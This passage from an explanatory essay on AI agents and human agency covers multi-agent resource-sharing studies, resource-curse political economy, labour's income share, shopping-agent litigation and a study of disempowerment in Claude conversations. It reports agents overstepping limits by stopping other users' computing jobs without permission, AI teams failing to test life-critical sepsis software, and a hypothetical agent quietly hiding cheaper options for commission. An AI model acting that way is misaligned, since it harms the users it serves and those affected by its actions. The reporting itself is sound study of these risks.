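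Small differences between agents can be enough to make them choose differently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they divided their requests well. Groups of OpenAI's Sol agents completed 6.0 on average. This rose to 7.25 when each agent in a group received a different number, but fell to 5.1 when they all received the same one. Gemini also did better with different numbers, while Claude Haiku made the same choice in every case.

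Different users usually want different things, which makes sharing harder. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. The table shows results for two Claude models when team members could message each other. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the third gives the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked on time while rebooking anyone they displaced.

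| Setting | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the team did. In the team, another agent had usually been sent the request, but it often placed the order before the message entered its working context. At least one agent overrode the request in 65% to 77% of the team runs, depending on the model.

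Agents in larger teams were also less active. As the number of agents sharing the computing budget grew from four to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Millidge considers communication a condition for cooperation, but it did not ensure cooperation here. In the clinic, most models did at least as well without direct messages, since the agents could still read shared patient notes.

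Simple changes often helped. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's score rose to 95%, higher than its coordinator's. Blocking an agent from placing a group order until it had read its messages turned 73% of Opus 5's failed runs into successes, compared with 46% when the runs were repeated without this change. Separate agents can therefore work well under good rules, but someone has to write those rules and get every user's agent to follow them.

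A better result for the group can also leave one user worse off. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission, between four and seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without this interference. A user whose job was stopped might reasonably object, even if the job was less important. A coordinator avoids open conflict, but it also decides whose work matters most. The score therefore measures how well a group uses its resources more than how much control each person has.

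### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents that share a goal can produce a result that none of them would have chosen alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a single agent or a team of agents (a manager and eight programmers) to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and missing a case was fatal. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

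No agent or team could meet both the goal for catching sepsis and the goal for limiting cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people, which alone brings the average cost to $1,445. Every agent or team therefore had to decide how many lives to risk to save money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a model's gap on one task was a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

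Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Team members were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team did. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to four points. The link was weaker in the news task.

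Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety document first. Together these changes raised the share of cases caught to 32 percentage points above an ordinary team's. This is better evidence for the explanation than the statistical adjustment, because the experiment changed who was responsible and the result changed too. But the experiment tested only Claude models, and another company's agents might divide responsibility differently.

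### What field data could settle

Evidence from real markets in which agents deal with agents is still scarce. The German petrol study suggests how to collect it. If sellers had to report which software set each price, researchers would not have to guess which sellers used it. They could compare places where one seller uses an AI agent with places where all of them do. If margins rose only in the second group, the agents would probably be weakening competition. Buyers' agents need testing too, since they could push prices back down by comparing every offer or push them up by accepting the first.

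Measuring deception requires much larger samples than laboratory studies have used. Researchers would need about 36,000 sales pitches from each version of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in misleading pitches from 2.3% to 2.6%. Large shopping sites could supply that many, along with data on returns and complaints. Comparing sellers with many rivals to sellers with none would show whether competition itself makes agents less honest.

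User outcomes are the hardest to measure, because one person's gain may be another's loss. Suppose a clinic gave AI agents to half its patients, and those patients got earlier appointments. The trial would look like a success even if the agents had only pushed everyone else back in the queue. A fairer test would give agents to all the patients at some clinics and none at others, then compare how long everyone waited.

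## Do institutions neglect people they no longer need?

Kulveit and colleagues claim that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. Researchers can compare clinics that use AI agents with clinics that don't, but they can't randomly give some countries a government that doesn't need its citizens, so they have to rely on imperfect comparisons. Some governments have lived on oil instead of taxes, others have suddenly needed millions of soldiers, and every rich country supports many people who do no paid work.

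### Oil money instead of taxes

A rentier state gets much of its income from rents, such as oil revenue, that come from abroad and go directly to the government. Few citizens take part in producing this income. The government can therefore keep taxes low, which leaves citizens with little to withhold.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) describes several ways oil revenue could protect a ruler. People who pay little tax may be less likely to demand a say in how the government spends its money. The ruler can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, keep independent groups from forming, or pay for a larger security force.

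Ross tested the theory with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, comparing each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its fuel exports as a share of its economy. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries and the country's earlier score. An increase of one standard deviation in oil reliance, a typical difference between countries, lowered the score by 0.49 points over five years. A country as reliant on oil as Angola or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points.

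Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. The theory predicts this, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were also more democratic. But accounting for those taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, so the loss of taxpayers' leverage seems to be a fairly small part of the explanation.

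Ross also reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he compared each country only with its own past, which weakens the result.

### Why the same data gave opposite answers

Countries with oil may have been less democratic for reasons that predate oil production. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore tracked countries over time, using records from 1800 onward. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

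Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, analysed the same data and found a curse that began around 1980. They argue that most of the earlier years reveal very little about what happens when governments live on oil money, because governments received little of it then. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. One estimate puts governments' share of oil profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974.

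Andersen and Ross also object that the country-by-country comparisons had no control group. Suppose oil states rise from 20 to 30 on a 100-point democracy scale while other states rise from 40 to 70. Comparing each country with its own past makes oil look harmless, but the oil states gained 20 points less than the others. In the real data, countries without much oil became democratic after 1980 at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

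This is a good answer to Haber and Menaldo, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the curse began in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by about one point out of 100 over five years. If it began in 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross also admit they can't prove that government takeovers of the oil industry caused the change.

Other researchers disagree. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find that oil has no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and civil rights. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think any curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers, became democracies late in the twentieth century, and that oil may have helped some new democracies survive.

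*Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) is the study closest to the question about AI. It used much better data on government revenue than earlier studies and found strong evidence of a resource curse, which it traced mainly to changes in where governments get their money. The effect appeared over the long term, so if a shift from taxing wages to taxing AI companies worked the same way, voters might notice nothing for years.

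Andersen and Ross cite several studies in which oil income helped autocracies survive but had no effect on democracies on average. This is somewhat reassuring for countries that already hold free elections. The evidence suggests that a government with its own income finds it easier to refuse its people new rights, but there is much less evidence that it will take away the rights they already have.

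### Who gets rights in an oil state

A government can refuse people a vote without neglecting them. Qatar's citizens have little power over their government, but they receive free health care and well-paid public jobs. Migrants make up about nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, yet they have far fewer rights. If governments simply rewarded the people whose work they needed, Qatar would treat its migrants better than its citizens.

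Qatar can replace individual migrants and deport those who cause trouble. Being useful gives people bargaining power only if they can refuse to work without being replaced. AI may therefore weaken many workers' bargaining power long before it can do every job, because employers need only a credible substitute for those who complain.

Even governments with plenty of oil have needed some of their workers. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers stopped most of the country's oil production and helped bring down the Shah a few months later. If AI systems had run the wells and refineries, a strike could not have stopped production in this way. A highly automated state might therefore depend on its people even less than oil states have.

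### Norway had a democracy before it had oil

Norway began producing oil in 1973. *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011) argues that the money benefited most citizens because the country already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and a strong labour movement. Most voters earned less than the average income, so they gained more from public services than from tax cuts. Norway has expensive petrol and good public hospitals, while some less democratic oil states win over influential groups with cheap petrol but provide poor health care.

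Norway's experience is good evidence that institutions built before a windfall can determine who benefits from it. It is weaker evidence that those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed its people, because Norway has never stopped needing them. Public spending on childcare and education helped women take paid work, and their participation in the labour force rose from under 40% to nearly 80%.

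The Finance Ministry's *Fiscal policy in 2026* shows that Norway still relies mostly on ordinary taxes. The government invests its oil income in a fund, and withdrawals from the fund cover 26.8% of planned spending for 2026. Taxes on the economy outside the oil industry cover roughly 70%.

But the fund's share is growing. It was 21.5% in 2024, and Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports that the government wants to spend 608.4 billion kroner of oil money in 2027, 5% more than in the 2026 budget. Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, reports a debate over whether Norway needs another rule to limit spending.

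A government that lives on investments also depends on financial markets. Between February and April 2025, Norway's fund fell from over 20,000 billion kroner to just under 18,000 billion, a loss almost as large as a year of government spending. A state that lived mainly on such a fund might worry more about investors than about its workers. Norway would be a better test of the claim by Kulveit and colleagues if the fund paid for 80% of government spending and most citizens had no work to withhold.

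### Armies and the vote

A government that needs millions of soldiers has a reason to offer them something. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men aged 21 or over, and it rewarded military service by lowering the age to 19 for men who had served in the war. It also took the vote away from most conscientious objectors for five years.

The same law fits the theory less well for women. It gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification, but many of the women who had worked in weapons factories were younger and had to wait until 1928.

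Mass armies also affected taxes and welfare. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), found that countries which mobilised large armies for the First World War raised their top tax rates much more than countries that did not. They argue that governments could not easily ask poor men to risk their lives while rich men profited from the war. Herbert Obinger and Carina Schmitt, in *The impact of the Second World War on postwar social spending* (2018), found that countries hit harder by that war spent more on social programmes into the 1960s. Part of that spending went to widows, orphans and wounded soldiers, so it reflects the harm the war did to people as well as their bargaining power.

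In other cases, military service brought few rights or came long before them. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until 1965. Japan introduced conscription in 1873 and gave all adult men the vote only in 1925. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without a war.

Adam Przeworski's study of suffrage around the world, *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), finds that poorer men usually won the vote by threatening unrest, while women more often won it because political parties wanted their support. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) similarly attributes welfare states to fear of socialist revolution. People can threaten revolution even when nobody needs their work, but the threat would be much weaker against automated police.

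Carvalho also mentions Japan's samurai, whose skill with swords mattered little once peasants had modern rifles. Their case is a rare example of how a state treated a group it no longer needed. Samurai families received hereditary payments that took up a large part of the government's budget. In 1876, three years after conscription began, the government forced them to exchange the payments for bonds that paid most of them less. Some rebelled the next year, and the new conscript army defeated them.

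The samurai lost their privileges within a few years, while the peasants who replaced them waited half a century for the vote. Former samurai could at least become officials, teachers and police officers. Workers replaced by AI might have no comparable jobs to move into.

In the United States, veterans kept their benefits long after the government had stopped needing them as soldiers. In the early 1890s, almost 30 years after the Civil War, pensions for Union veterans and their families took about two-fifths of federal revenue. Politicians had raised the pensions because they still wanted the veterans' votes.

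### People who do no paid work

Pensioners are the most obvious counterexample to the idea that governments look after only the people whose work they need. Since 2011 the British government has promised to raise the state pension each year by earnings growth, inflation or 2.5%, whichever is highest, and it has nearly always done so. In 2016 it froze most benefits for people of working age for four years. If prices rise by 2% a year, a four-year freeze cuts the real value of a benefit by almost 8%. The government protected people who had mostly stopped working better than people who were working or might work again.

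Pensioners vote at high rates, and nearly every worker expects to become one. A 40-year-old who supports a good state pension is partly protecting her own future income. The same applies to sick pay and unemployment insurance. These programmes may continue to support people outside work because other voters expect to need the same protection.

That explanation would be worrying if AI replaced most workers. The remaining taxpayers would mainly be owners of capital, and few of them would expect to need a basic income, so self-interest would no longer give them a reason to support it. Everyone else would be a large majority but would have to rely on the vote.

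People born with severe disabilities are a better test than pensioners, because no adult can expect to join them. Many will never do paid work, yet their legal rights in rich countries have grown since the 1970s. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 banned discrimination in employment and public services. Self-interest explains part of the support for such laws, since anyone can become disabled later or have a disabled child, but campaigning and moral beliefs mattered too. The main doubt is whether this protection would extend to most of the population. Supporting one person on $20,000 a year costs ten workers $2,000 each, while supporting ten people at that level would cost a single taxpayer $200,000. A very productive AI economy might make even that affordable.

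Nazi Germany shows how badly such protection can fail. Its propaganda described disabled people as a financial burden, and by August 1941 the regime had murdered about 70,000 patients in gas chambers. Hitler then officially halted the programme after protests from relatives and church leaders, but medical staff kept killing patients in secret. The patients had no leverage, but the regime wanted their relatives' support during the war.

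This case supports the view that people outside work are safer when they have allies whom the state needs. But other governments also paid for the care of disabled people and did not murder them, so economic incentives can't fully explain the murders. Overall, the evidence suggests that a minority can keep its rights without being economically useful if laws, voters and moral beliefs support it, but no country has tested whether a majority could.

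### Labour's share of American income

Workers' share of income is an early, imperfect sign of whether an economy is coming to depend on them less. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half.

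Gross domestic income is all the income earned from production in the country. Besides employees' pay and benefits, it includes profits, rent, interest, the earnings of self-employed people, and taxes on production and imports. It also includes depreciation, an allowance for equipment wearing out.

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that labour's share of income had stayed at around 60% for over a century. That figure comes from the Penn World Table, an international database that counts part of what self-employed people earn as labour income, along with employees' pay. If employees receive 50 out of a total income of 100 and self-employed people receive 8, labour's share is 50% counting only employees and 58% counting everything the self-employed earn. So it would be a mistake to conclude that labour's share fell by ten percentage points in under two years.

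The share going to employees alone has fallen from about 58% around 1970, and much of that decline came before modern AI. Economists have blamed weaker unions, foreign competition, earlier automation and the growth of very profitable companies that employ few people. Tariffs can also lower the share, because they count as taxes on imports. A boom in building data centres can lower it too, because chips lose value quickly, which raises depreciation. The share would then fall because companies were buying AI equipment, even if that equipment had not yet replaced anyone.

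Employees' share of total income can fall even as their pay rises, if total income grows faster. To find out how much AI contributes to a falling share, economists would need to remove depreciation and taxes from the figures, then compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times.

### If AI can do most work

Economic models can show how workers' share of income might change if AI keeps improving. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) considers a future in which computers can do all valuable work. It distinguishes work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, from work the economy could grow without, which might include some live performance. As computing power expands, machines take over all the work that growth depends on, while people may keep some of the rest.

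As in Bostrom's scenario, a person's wage approaches the cost of a machine substitute. In this model, that cost is the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. Suppose replacing all human workers would take H units of computing power and the economy already has Q units. Labour's share of income is then H / (H + Q). If H and Q are equal, workers receive half of all income. If the economy has 99 times as much computing power as needed to replace them, workers receive 1%.

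Workers could lose almost all their bargaining power even if wages don't collapse. Wages could stay high because the computing power needed to replace a worker might be expensive, but a strike by every worker would reduce the economy's output by only 1%. This outcome is much gentler than the one in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages fall.

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that governments could rely more on consumption taxes as income from work shrinks. If AI systems later used a growing share of the economy's resources themselves, governments might have to tax those systems directly.

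A consumption tax gives a government only a weak reason to keep its citizens prosperous if they live on payments from that government. If someone receives $28,000 a year from the government and pays back $5,600 in consumption tax, supporting her still costs the government $22,400. It would gain financially from her prosperity only if she had another source of income, such as shares.

These models describe what happens to income after AI can do nearly everything, but they can't establish whether or when that will happen. They also leave out politics, so they can't show how a government would treat people whose work added 1% to the economy.

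### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from places where tax revenue moves from wages to capital while the total stays about the same. Suppose two counties each collect $1 billion a year, one mostly from residents' earnings and the other mostly from data centres that employ few people. If schools and clinics got worse in the second county, the claim that governments neglect people they no longer need would become much more convincing.

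Loudoun County, Virginia, is an early test of whether governments neglect residents whose taxes they need less, because data centres pay a large part of its property tax. In 2025, after residents complained, its elected board ended the automatic right to build data centres in parts of the county and required public hearings instead. Officials still responded to voters who objected to an important source of revenue. But the test is limited, because Loudoun has many well-paid residents who can move away, and many of its rules are set by state and national governments that still rely on taxing wages.

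Researchers should look at political responsiveness as well as services, since oil states have often provided good services without giving people power. They could record what residents with different incomes want from the government, then check whose wishes it follows as it relies less on taxes on wages. The effects of oil revenue appeared slowly, so the study might need to run for 10 or 20 years.

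It should also include residents who can't vote, such as many immigrants. If services declined only for them, that would suggest the vote protects people even after the government stops needing their taxes. If services declined for voters too, elections would be a poor substitute for bargaining power.

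## What individuals can do

An individual can choose which services she relies on, what software acts for her, how she views a social network and which decisions she leaves to an AI system. These choices mostly protect agency at the level of personal choice. Some also add to her bargaining power, usually because a company would rather fix a problem than lose her. She can't decide alone how her government raises money, or stop two petrol stations' pricing programs from matching each other's prices.

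### Keeping a way out

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people treated badly by an organisation can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Exit costs the organisation money but doesn't show its managers what went wrong. Managers can learn this from complaints, though they can also ignore them.

Managers have more reason to listen when the person complaining could leave. Suppose a customer brings a phone company $300 a year in profit, and solving her problem would cost $50. If she has no alternative, the company loses nothing by ignoring her. If there is a 40% chance that she will switch, ignoring her costs $120 on average, so the company should solve the problem. But if switching takes a weekend, and the company knows that only one in ten customers in her position will bother, ignoring her costs only $30 on average, and the company probably won't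 solve the problem.

She therefore gains bargaining power by making it easier to leave, even if she stays. She can keep accounts with two providers, store documents in formats that other programs can open, and use an email address that doesn't depend on her internet company. Since 2018, EU law has given people the right to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to many of the companies they use. With AI assistants, she can keep her notes and standing instructions in her own files and sometimes give the same work to another company's model. These habits would have made it easier to keep working in June 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models. They take some time and may require a second subscription.

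Exit works best against a single company that earns money from the person leaving. It works poorly against a state, because emigrating is expensive and another country has to let the person in. It also works poorly against a social network, because users can't take their friends with them, even though they can download their photos.

Even when leaving a company is easy, it does little good if all the rivals behave the same way. Suppose three banks have 1,000 customers each, and each bank annoys 100 of them into leaving every year. If those who leave split evenly between the other two banks, each bank loses 100 customers and gains 100. No manager sees revenue fall, and customers keep looking for a better bank that doesn't exist. Hirschman worried about this kind of competition, and pricing software could make it more common. In the German towns where both petrol stations adopted the software,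 a driver who left one over its prices would usually have found that the other had raised its prices too.

Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly despite competition from lorries because the customers most likely to complain had switched to road transport and public money covered the railway's losses. Someone who can leave a failing school or platform may be right to do so, but those who stay may lose their best advocate.

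### An agent that works for its user

A personal agent is an AI agent that acts for one user in dealings with companies, platforms and other agents. It protects personal choice and can add some bargaining power by making the user's threat to leave more credible. An insurer that profits because customers are unwilling to read 12 policies is more likely to lose a customer whose agent reads them all. The agent is much less useful when every insurer charges the same high price. For scarce things such as clinic appointments, giving each user a separate agent can even leave the group worse off, as Paliskara and colleagues found in *Worse Together*.

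The agent's provider may also earn money from sellers. Suppose two kettles would suit the user equally well, one at $30 and one at $36. The seller of the $36 kettle pays the provider a 10% commission, and the other seller pays nothing. If the agent recommends the $36 kettle, the provider earns $3.60 and the user spends $6 more than she needed to. She may never find out, because the agent can leave the cheaper kettle off its list without lying about it.

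Paying for the agent helps if the provider fears losing her as a subscriber. If she is worth another $120 to the provider, a 3% chance of losing her costs it as much as the commission brings in. She could therefore make the bias unprofitable by checking just over 3% of her purchases, provided that each check would expose the bias and that she would then cancel. Asking a rival company's agent the same question is an easy check, though it would miss the bias if both providers took commission from the same seller. The provider may also know that hardly anyone checks.

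An open-weight model running on the user's own computer removes some of these conflicts. No company can read her requests on its servers, change the model's instructions or withdraw it. But training may have biased the model toward certain brands, and a search engine that sells advertising may still supply its list of kettles. She also has to maintain the software. The best open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so a model that fits on her laptop will be considerably weaker. That may not matter for comparing kettles, but it matters more if her agent has to negotiate with a stronger agent.

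### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

An AI agent that is loyal to its user still needs access to the sites where the user wants to shop. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon. The browser runs on the user's computer, but the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the agent to shop on its site. Perplexity chose not to attach a label that would have identified the Assistant as an AI agent and let Amazon block it.

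Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Amazon argued that Perplexity's Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Both companies claimed to be protecting shoppers from the other while having something to sell them.

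In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon an injunction against Perplexity's Assistant, but an appeals court put the order on hold and then overturned it on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the federal law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without permission. On the facts before the court, the user accesses Amazon's computers and the Assistant is her tool, since Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's directly. Smith also warned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity get in. EFF, a digital rights group that had explained the technology to the court, called the result right both legally and technically.

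Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The victory is narrow. Smith did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, or whether more control over the Assistant would change the answer. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) interprets the ruling as covering agents that run on a shopper's own machine. An agent that logs in from its provider's servers might therefore get less protection, while a fully local one should have an even stronger case than Comet. The opinion also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

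Amazon has since turned to those terms. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking conditions they had agreed to. The Perplexity dispute was then back in the district court, and the contract law question was still open.

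Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says the agent can't see passwords. A shop has good reasons to want to know whether a person or a program is placing an order, since thieves use programs too. But a shop that can identify agents can also turn them away because they ignore its advertisements. For now, shoppers in the western states that this court covers have some protection from hacking law when they use a tool like Comet, but much less protection if a shop blocks their agent or closes their account.

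### Using a network without its interface

Leaving a social network means leaving the people on it, so some users stay and try to change how they see its content. Adversarial interoperability, which connects a new tool to a service without the service owner's permission, makes this possible in two main ways. An alternative client is a separate program that fetches messages from the network and displays them in its own way. A filter changes a page after it reaches the user's browser, and can hide suggested posts, remove like counts, or sort the remaining posts by date.

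Both protect personal choice against a ranking algorithm, because the company's measure no longer decides everything the user sees. But a filter can work only with what the server sends. Suppose a user's friends write 300 posts in a day, and the network sends her 60 posts, of which 20 are from friends. The filter can delete the other 40 and sort the 20, but it can't show her friends' remaining 280 posts, because they never reached her computer. A client that could request all 300 would give her much more control, and the company would have more reason to block it.

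American courts have treated such tools differently. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people's contacts from several social networks on one page. In 2016 an appeals court held it liable under the hacking law because it kept triggering messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. BrandTotal offered a browser extension that recorded data Facebook had already sent to the user. In 2022 a lower court declined to treat this as hacking. Smith found that neither case closely matched Comet, which does more than record. The three decisions suggest that a tool is safer if it runs on the user's machine and works on pages she has opened herself. A developer could hardly rely on that, since one decision came from a lower court and another depended on the details of one product.

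Companies can often stop a tool without going to court, by changing the format of their pages, limiting how many requests it can make, or closing the accounts of people who use it. In 2021 Facebook permanently banned Louis Barclay, the developer of a browser extension that emptied a user's feed by unfollowing every friend, group and page. In December 2023 Apple blocked Beeper Mini, an app that let people use iMessage on Android phones, within days of its launch. Phone apps are much harder to filter than web pages, and American copyright law restricts breaking the digital locks that protect software.

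Users also have to trust whoever writes the tool. A client that can read a person's messages can copy them, including messages from friends who never agreed to that. Some of the companies' security objections are therefore reasonable, even when they also serve the companies' interests. The safest filters need no password, run entirely on the user's device and have public code. Someone still has to repair them whenever the network changes its pages, and volunteers can tire of doing this.

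### Choosing what to delegate

People can also lose control through an AI system they like and chose freely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They consider someone disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so they mostly measured the potential for each problem. They rated that potential as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion, the user systematically left moral questions to Claude, or she handed over many decisions in different parts of her life.

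One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. Anthropic reports severe potential in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development.

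Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs of such regretted or mistaken actions in 0.018% of conversations, and signs of users adopting false beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, since most people who regret a message don't return to say so.

Claude seldom pushed people into any of this. Users asked what to do, whether they were wrong or what to write, and usually accepted the answer. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential were rated positively more often than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had come to believe something false.

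The rates are rough because the check on them was loose. Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of the human raters', but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" counted as close to "severe". The study also covers only one company's users, examines each conversation in isolation, and bases its findings about approval on people who chose to leave a rating. Still, since the users who were most successfully misled had the least reason to complain, the approval pattern is a warning to anyone who plans to judge an assistant by how helpful it feels.

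People are safer if they decide in advance what to hand over to an AI system. Someone who has already decided what would count as a good result delegates only a task, but if she leaves that to the system, she also delegates the choice of aims. She has set the aim herself if she asks for a flat under $1,500 a month within half an hour of work. If she asks where she should live, the system has to decide how much she should care about money, quiet or being near her sister. She can test herself by writing down, before reading the answer, something that would make it a bad one. If she can't think of anything, she probably hasn't chosen her aim yet.

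Many requests to AI systems involve both deciding what matters and working out how to do it. If someone asks a system to plan her week, it has to decide whether the gym matters more than visiting her mother. She could rank them herself and leave only the timetable to the system. She could also decide what she wants to say in a difficult message before asking for help with its grammar.

People can still use AI for personal questions, since they often discover what they want by talking. Sharma and colleagues give their lowest risk rating to conversations in which Claude helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. Losing a skill also doesn't always reduce agency. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where she wants using GPS.

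The rule protects personal choice against assistants that developers have trained to please. Following it takes time and sometimes leads to a worse decision than the system would have made. It is also hardest to follow when it matters most. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Someone in that state is unlikely to stop and separate her tasks from her aims, and a friend or a doctor may help her more than the rule would.

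### How far one courier can get

The courier in the earlier example delivers meals through an app, and each delivery takes her 20 minutes. Half the offers pay $4 and half pay $8, and while she waits an offer arrives every five minutes on average. If she accepts everything, she earns an average of $6 every 25 minutes, or $14.40 an hour before petrol and repairs. If she declines the $4 offers, she waits ten minutes on average but earns $8 every half-hour, or $16 an hour.

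The app may send fewer offers to a courier who often declines them. If it halves her offers, she waits 20 minutes for each good one and earns only $12 an hour, less than if she had accepted everything. This is no longer true if she also uses a second app with similar offers.

| What the courier does | How the apps respond | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one app and accepts everything | No change | $14.40 |
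| Uses one app and declines $4 offers | No change | $16.00 |
| Uses one app and declines $4 offers | It halves her offers | $12.00 |
| Uses two apps and declines $4 offers | No change | $19.20 |
| Uses two apps and declines $4 offers | Both halve her offers | $16.00 |
| Uses two apps and declines the cheaper half of offers | Both cut all pay by a quarter | $14.40 |

Being able to switch between two apps earns her more than accepting everything from one, even if both penalise her for being choosy. But when both apps cut their pay, her earnings fall back to where they started, however well she chooses. The $19.20 also depends on other couriers not doing the same. Couriers joining a second app doesn't lead customers to order more, so if every courier signs up to both, they share the same number of deliveries.

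Software of her own would help a little. A small model on her phone could record each offer and work out which streets and hours pay best. In 2021 an app called Para went further. Before couriers for the American company DoorDash accepted a job, Para showed them the full payment, including the part of the tip that DoorDash hid. DoorDash objected that Para collected couriers' login details, much as Amazon now objects to Muse.

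She can also choose her own goals. For example, she may plan to be home by nine when the app offers her a $15 bonus for five more deliveries, which would take about two more hours. The bonus may be worth taking, but she will judge it better if she decided how she wanted to spend the evening before she saw the offer.

A courier can't tell from her own records why her job offers slowed down, because a penalty for declining jobs looks the same as low demand. Records from 50 couriers on the same evening could separate the two, since a penalty would affect only those who had declined. She also has very little leverage if she complains and threatens to leave on her own.

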